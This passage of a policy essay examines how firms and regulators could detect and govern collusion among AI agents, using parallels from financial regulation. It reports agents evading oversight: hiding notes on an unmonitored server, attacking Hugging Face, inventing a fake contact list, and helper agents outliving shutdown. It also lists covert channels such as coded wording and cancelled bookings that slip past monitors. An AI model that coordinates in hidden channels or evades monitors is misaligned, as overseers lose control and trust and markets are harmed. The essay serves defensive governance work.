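It also helps that AI agents don't personally profit from their work. Nasdaq dealers kept spreads wide because they made money from it. An AI purchasing agent keeps none of the money it saves, so if it can finish its task in the monitored channel, it may have no reason to use another.

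Copies of one model may not need a channel to coordinate. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Two copies of one model would probably agree more often. Suppose agents from two rival firms each choose an opening bid from ten round figures. If every figure is equally likely, the bids match one time in ten. If both agents run on a model that picks one figure 70 per cent of the time and three others 10 per cent each, the bids match with probability 0.7² + 3 × 0.1², or 52 per cent, without the agents exchanging any signal.

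Traders who wanted to keep prices up had to phone each other, and some of those calls became evidence. Copies of the same model can make matching bids without communicating, so they leave no such evidence, and a screen designed to detect collusion among human bidders might flag them even when they compete honestly. But language models aren't always this predictable, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) cites research that found less coordination among them than among simpler programs that learn by trial and error.

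Information also leaves fewer traces than money. If Madoff had really bought shares for his clients, the depository would have recorded the purchases, but an agent can tell another that plant 12 needs no steel without any central service recording it. It may not even need to send a message. Reid and colleagues describe a public experiment, the AI Village, in which one agent invented a list of 93 contacts and another created an empty file with the list's name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four of them spent four days looking for the list, although people kept telling them it wasn't real. An overseer who relies on outside records will see coordination only when it leads to something like an order or a payment.

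The greatest advantage that overseers of AI agents have over financial regulators is that a developer can inspect, retrain or stop its agents. It can also rerun an agent's work with a communication channel removed, which a regulator can't do with a trader. But these powers help only if someone uses them, and OpenAI didn't use them in time to prevent the Hugging Face attack. When an operator runs an openly available model on its own computers, there may be no developer watching. Reid and colleagues also point out that helper agents can keep running after the agent that started them is stopped. Training agents against a monitor may teach them to hide misbehaviour instead of giving it up, a risk that *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) also raises.

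### A monitored channel that agents would choose

The history of finance provides good evidence for making monitored channels more attractive to AI agents. Money market funds shrank for a time once US banks could offer market rates, and dollar swaps stayed under US rules because dealers would have lost most of their trading partners by leaving. Bans without a usable alternative worked less well. Banks prohibited staff from using WhatsApp for business, for example, but staff kept using it.

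*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal survey, describes work by Alan Chan and colleagues on services that could make an official channel more useful to agents, such as ways to make promises binding and to undo mistaken actions. If the purchasing firm's message system let an agent cancel a wrong order within an hour, the agent would have a practical reason to order through it.

Reid and colleagues recommend that agents exchange forms with fixed fields instead of free text. In their example, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney. If the chatbot passes on a plain sentence, the booking agent guesses the missing details and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. When it receives a form with the departure airport blank, the booking agent stops and asks for it. Forms like this prevent mistakes and are easier for a reviewer to check than free text.

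However, a form covers only the needs its designer expected. The agent that needed a protein file in May 2026 might have found no field for requesting it. The channel therefore needs a way to send unusual requests to a person who can grant them.

A good channel should also be available consistently. A company that offers one for some tasks and removes it for others might teach its agents to build replacements, as seems to have happened at OpenAI.

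### Names for agents and a log that someone else keeps

Ordinary logs share a weakness with the statements Madoff's clients received, which his own firm produced. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out that the same party usually writes, stores and displays the record of its own behaviour. Agents also often borrow an employee's login, so the log can't distinguish the agent's actions from the employee's.

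Giving each agent its own identity and a named owner addresses the second problem. Firms can already do this internally. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) describes Microsoft products that assign each agent a unique identity and help administrators find agents with no accountable owner.

For the first problem, an outside company could hold the log. When several firms' agents work together, Reid and colleagues suggest that each firm also add a cryptographic signature to its part of the record, which only that firm can make but anyone can check. The firm then can't quietly rewrite the record. But a signature shows only that the firm stood by the record, not that the record is true, and Madoff could have signed his false statements. The purchasing firm would still need to compare its log with something its agents didn't write, such as a supplier's list of orders.

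An outside log also records only what passes through it. OpenAI's agents left their notes on a server meant for software packages, so even a complete log of their official messages would not have included those notes.

Identity is much harder to establish between strangers. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents that one organisation governs, agents from several organisations under agreed rules, and agents on the open internet, where no one has the authority to issue identities or make anyone use them. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) notes that a developer owns the logs in a closed system, while no one has a central view of an open network. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers linked more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, an average of almost 90 each. One person could use that many accounts to make an agent look widely trusted.

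The technical standards for agent identities mostly exist, but Reid and colleagues say there is no widely trusted issuer like Let's Encrypt, the free service that provides many websites with the certificates browsers check. They suggest that a government-funded standards body might take on this role, but none has. Without such an issuer, participation is voluntary, and an operator with something to hide can stay out.

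*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a narrower system. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the traffic and ask it to intervene. Under the proposal, the victim would submit what it had seen, and the vendor would identify which run was responsible. Agents wouldn't have to reveal their operators to every website they visit, much as a number plate lets the police trace a car without displaying the driver's name.

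The German wiki's moderator could have used such a system if he had known about it, but vendors would have to take part. If only some did, agents' coordination might move to the other vendors' systems, much as deposits moved to havens that hadn't signed the tax treaties of 2009.

### Rules for the purchase, whatever the channel

A firm could avoid a rule that covers only messages between agents by replacing its 40 agents with one. Spain avoided a similar problem by requiring banks to hold capital against the risk they kept, whatever legal form it took. In the same way, a rule that requires a signature based on the purchasing firm's monthly total for each material would apply whether the agents split the order in the shared document, in a calendar or without any discussion.

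*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* makes a similar point about technical controls. Many can allow or block an agent's access to a payment system, but the firm needs to control how much the agent pays and to whom.

Such a rule is much harder to write for information. If the firm required a record of anything at one plant that affected an order at another, it would have to record harmless delivery notices and even weather reports, and it would again have more records than anyone could read.

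Brunnermeier argues for simple, strict rules when the regulated party understands the market better than the regulator, because a finely adjusted rule gives that party more to exploit. He accepts that strict rules burden good and bad activity alike. The evidence from finance only partly supports him. Spain's flat charge held up, but the majority test in FIN 46, also a simple rule, failed, and the broader judgement that replaced it worked better. Even a simple rule has to cover the obvious substitutes for the activity it restricts.

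Borders make this harder because operators might exploit differences between countries' rules, a problem Idowu and colleagues acknowledge they don't address. An agent can write to a foreign server as easily as a local one, so it would help to apply the rule to the operator and its purchases, regardless of where the agents exchange messages.

### Can payment systems act as a chokepoint?

*Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (Denton, 2025), a post on a Bank of England staff blog, proposes using the payment system to control agents. Most payments pass through a fairly small number of banks, card networks and messaging systems, which can see and block them. Anti-money-laundering rules already depend on this. Governments could require operators to register their agents' wallets, limit what the agents buy or how much they spend, and have unusual payments flagged. They could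 also prepare powers to cut off agents in an emergency. Denton sees it as an advantage that governments could relax these controls if the danger turned out smaller than they feared.

An agent could use crypto instead, but Denton argues that it would still need ordinary money for most purchases, so the services that exchange the two would remain chokepoints. He expects large exchanges to dominate even decentralised networks, though he doesn't rule out crypto weakening this control.

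Some of the necessary technology is already in use. In January 2026, Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets the shop, its bank and the card issuer recognise when an agent makes a purchase, according to Reid and colleagues. An agent that uses a person's saved card details without such a service may still look like that person.

Spending limits should apply to an owner's total rather than to each agent's wallet, because agents could split payments as money launderers split deposits. If each wallet could spend $10,000 a day, the purchasing firm's 40 agents could still spend $400,000 a day between them. Mandatory alerts could lead payment firms to report too much, as banks did. Denton doesn't estimate how well payment controls have worked in finance, so it is unclear how well they would work with agents.

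Low limits would also miss small mistakes. Denton mentions an OpenAI agent that spent $31 on a dozen eggs for a journalist without asking first.

A larger problem is that agents can do a lot without paying for anything. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 while running on computers that OpenAI was already paying for, which counts against Denton's claim that AI systems without financial access can't act at a meaningful scale in today's economy. Payment controls could stop the purchasing agents from paying for a split order, but they couldn't stop the agents from telling each other which plants need steel.

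### Screens, replays and sealed bids

Screens on prices and orders should carry over fairly well, although copies of one model could cause false alarms. Idowu and colleagues add that in a new market, nobody may know what honest competition between agents looks like, so a screen would have no baseline for comparison.

An operator can run agents again, which helps solve this problem. If the purchasing agents' orders fit together suspiciously well, the firm could replay the month in a simulation with the shared document closed. If the pattern disappears, the agents probably coordinated through the document. If it remains, they may be using another channel or thinking alike. Idowu and colleagues suggest tests of this kind. The firm would need several replays because agents can act differently each time, even from the same starting point.

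One firm's data won't reveal much about collusion with its competitors. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) proposes that financial regulators run monitoring agents that receive anonymised data from many firms and look for suspicious patterns across them. Independent auditors would provide a separate check. Reid and colleagues argue that such data sharing has to be compulsory when the aim is to detect collusion, since the operators may profit from colluding.

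Suspending agents automatically when a marketplace's screen detects matching price rises seems too quick, because even a fairly accurate screen can flag more honest markets than collusive ones. An alarm should first lead to a replay or a closer look at the logs, and the marketplace should suspend agents only if the evidence gets stronger.

It may be easier to remove the signals that agents use. Idowu and colleagues cite sealed bids, which let a cartel member undercut the others without being noticed immediately. They also cite a case in which the European Commission had container shipping companies stop announcing price rises they hadn't committed to. The purchasing firm could likewise hide each agent's bids from the others, but two of its plants might then bid against each other for the same steel.

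### Rewards for agents or staff who report

Leniency has worked well against some human cartels. Idowu and colleagues give the example of the truck maker MAN, which avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a cartel to the European Commission. They suggest giving agents similar incentives. The first agent to report collusion could escape punishment, or separate monitoring agents could earn rewards for finding it.

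Banerjee proposes a scheme for programs that set prices. Two sellers are both charging $10 when one cuts its price to $9. If the other retaliates with an even lower price, the marketplace makes up the first seller's lost revenue. The threat of retaliation therefore no longer deters price cuts, and each seller has a reason to cut first. In theory, prices fall without the marketplace having to pay.

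Rewards could also produce false reports. Say an agent gains 100 points when a reviewer confirms its report and loses 25 when the reviewer rejects it. If q is the chance of confirmation, the agent gains by reporting whenever

100q > 25(1 − q)

With the penalty, the agent gains by reporting only when q is above 20 per cent, whereas without it the agent would gain by reporting every suspicion, however weak. Idowu and colleagues also warn that agents might take turns colluding and reporting to collect the rewards. An agent that has learned to match prices may not represent this as collusion, and would then have nothing to confess. Reviewers could also struggle to confirm reports, since an agent may offer only its own summary as evidence.

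These measures have had little testing. Idowu and colleagues describe their work as mainly conceptual and didn't run experiments on the full set. They also note that the measures can interfere with each other. For example, a firm that restricts its agents' messages to prevent collusion might leave them no way to report it.

Rewards for staff look more promising. A person can spend the money, explain what happened and produce documents. Idowu and colleagues mention only briefly that US reward schemes in financial regulation seem to have brought in more good tips. Staff sometimes come across hidden coordination, as they did at OpenAI, but whoever receives the report still has to act on it.

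### When people can't follow an AI's reasons

Most of these proposals rely on people being able to understand the logs they read, which Brunnermeier questions. In ordinary markets, a seller may know something that a buyer doesn't, but the seller could explain it. An AI might act for reasons that don't translate into human concepts, even if it understands people well enough to predict what they will do. He calls this "asymmetric understanding".

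Brunnermeier's example is a 2016 game of Go between the champion Lee Sedol and the program AlphaGo. Commentators took AlphaGo's 37th move for a mistake and understood only later why it was strong. Similarly, a compliance officer might see every step of an agent's purchasing plan without being able to tell whether the plan serves the firm. She could ask the agent to explain, but the explanation would come from the same system, and she would have no independent way to check it. Brunnermeier says that if she has to approve the plan anyway, she approves it blindly.

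He concludes that the law might have to judge outcomes. If rival agents' prices look collusive, their operators could have to prove that they competed honestly. This would give operators a reason to keep good logs, since a firm without them would struggle to defend itself. But it could be unfair to firms whose agents run on the same model and set matching prices by chance, because they would have to prove that there was no collusion.

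Brunnermeier also doubts that regulators could simply switch off AI traders. If those traders make up most of a market's buyers and sellers, stopping them suddenly could cause a crisis. He suggests keeping a separate market for people to fall back on. On a smaller scale, the purchasing firm could keep a few human buyers who still know how to order steel.

He presents all this as an adverse scenario worth preparing for, not a forecast. The 2026 agents mostly don't fit that scenario. Anyone can understand a written request for a file, or why an agent would split an order. Experts came to understand even Move 37 once they had studied it.

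There are some signs of movement in his direction, though. Reid and colleagues cite the documentation for Claude Fable 5, which discusses the model's tendency to produce unreadable reasoning after training for performance. Agents might also develop shorthand just because it is efficient. If that happens, screens and records of actual orders will work better than reading messages, because they don't require understanding the agents' reasons.

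### What monitoring costs

An agent's log can include much more than messages to other agents. Ezell and colleagues want developers and operators to keep activity logs and information about the tools their agents use, so that investigators can request them after an incident. They acknowledge that an agent's reasoning or browsing history can be sensitive, which is one reason public incident databases rarely contain it. Giving investigators access on request protects privacy better than publishing the data, but the firm still has to collect it in advance.

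Monitoring agents can easily turn into monitoring the people who use them. If a buyer asks an agent to reschedule a meeting because of a hospital appointment, the log will contain the appointment. The firm could keep personal details out of the part that reviewers normally see, and forbid managers from using the log to judge staff. Without such limits, employees have a good reason to use a personal agent instead, which would move more coordination out of the firm's view.

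Small operators would pay more per agent. If an outside audit costs $20,000 a year, the purchasing firm pays $500 for each of its 40 agents, while a bakery with two agents pays $10,000 for each. Rules could exempt agents that can't spend much or affect outsiders. But a general exemption for small firms would recreate the boundary problem, because a large operator could divide its agents among small companies.

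Small firms could also buy logging from a shared provider. That would be cheaper, but the provider might hold confidential messages from many competitors, much as RealPage held landlords' data. The provider would need to be strictly banned from using the logs for pricing or for training pricing models.

### The purchasing firm tries the strongest package

The firm now combines the best-supported measures. Its message system is fast, shows each plant's confirmed stock and sends unusual requests to a person. Every agent has its own identity and a named owner. An outside company keeps the log, and the compliance officer reads a random sample of it. The firm adds up orders for the same material before it releases payment, and it gets a monthly list from each supplier. It hides each agent's bids from the others, limits the agents to approved services, screens their orders and rewards staff for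 useful tips.

The $120,000 steel order can no longer be paid for without a signature. Even if the agents agree on the split somewhere the officer can't see, the payment system adds up the three orders and stops them. Most everyday coordination should also stay in the message system, since it is now the easiest place to get an answer.

Some channels remain:

| Channel | What the firm can do | What it still misses |
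|---|---|---|
| Coded wording in official messages | Reword messages and screen the orders that follow | Codes that survive rewording and have little visible effect |
| File names, calendar entries and the timing of requests | Block services the agents don't need | Signals in the services they do need |
| Matching choices by copies of one model | Use different models and replay suspicious periods | Similar habits that the models have in common |
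| An employee's personal agent | Offer a better approved tool and reward tips | Use that nobody reports |
| Contact with a competitor's agents | Log what its own agents send and receive | The competitor's side of the exchange |

The competitor's agents are the hardest of these for the firm to deal with alone. Suppose agents from both firms book deliveries on a supplier's public calendar. One reserves a slot for 12 June and cancels it a minute later, and the other learns that this kind of cancellation means the first won't bid on the next contract. The purchasing firm's log shows an ordinary cancelled booking, and the payment system records nothing because no money has moved. The supplier might notice that cancellations tend to come before weak bidding, or a regulator with data from both firms might find the pattern. The compliance officer has only her own firm's data, and she could read every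 message its agents sent that month without finding anything wrong.
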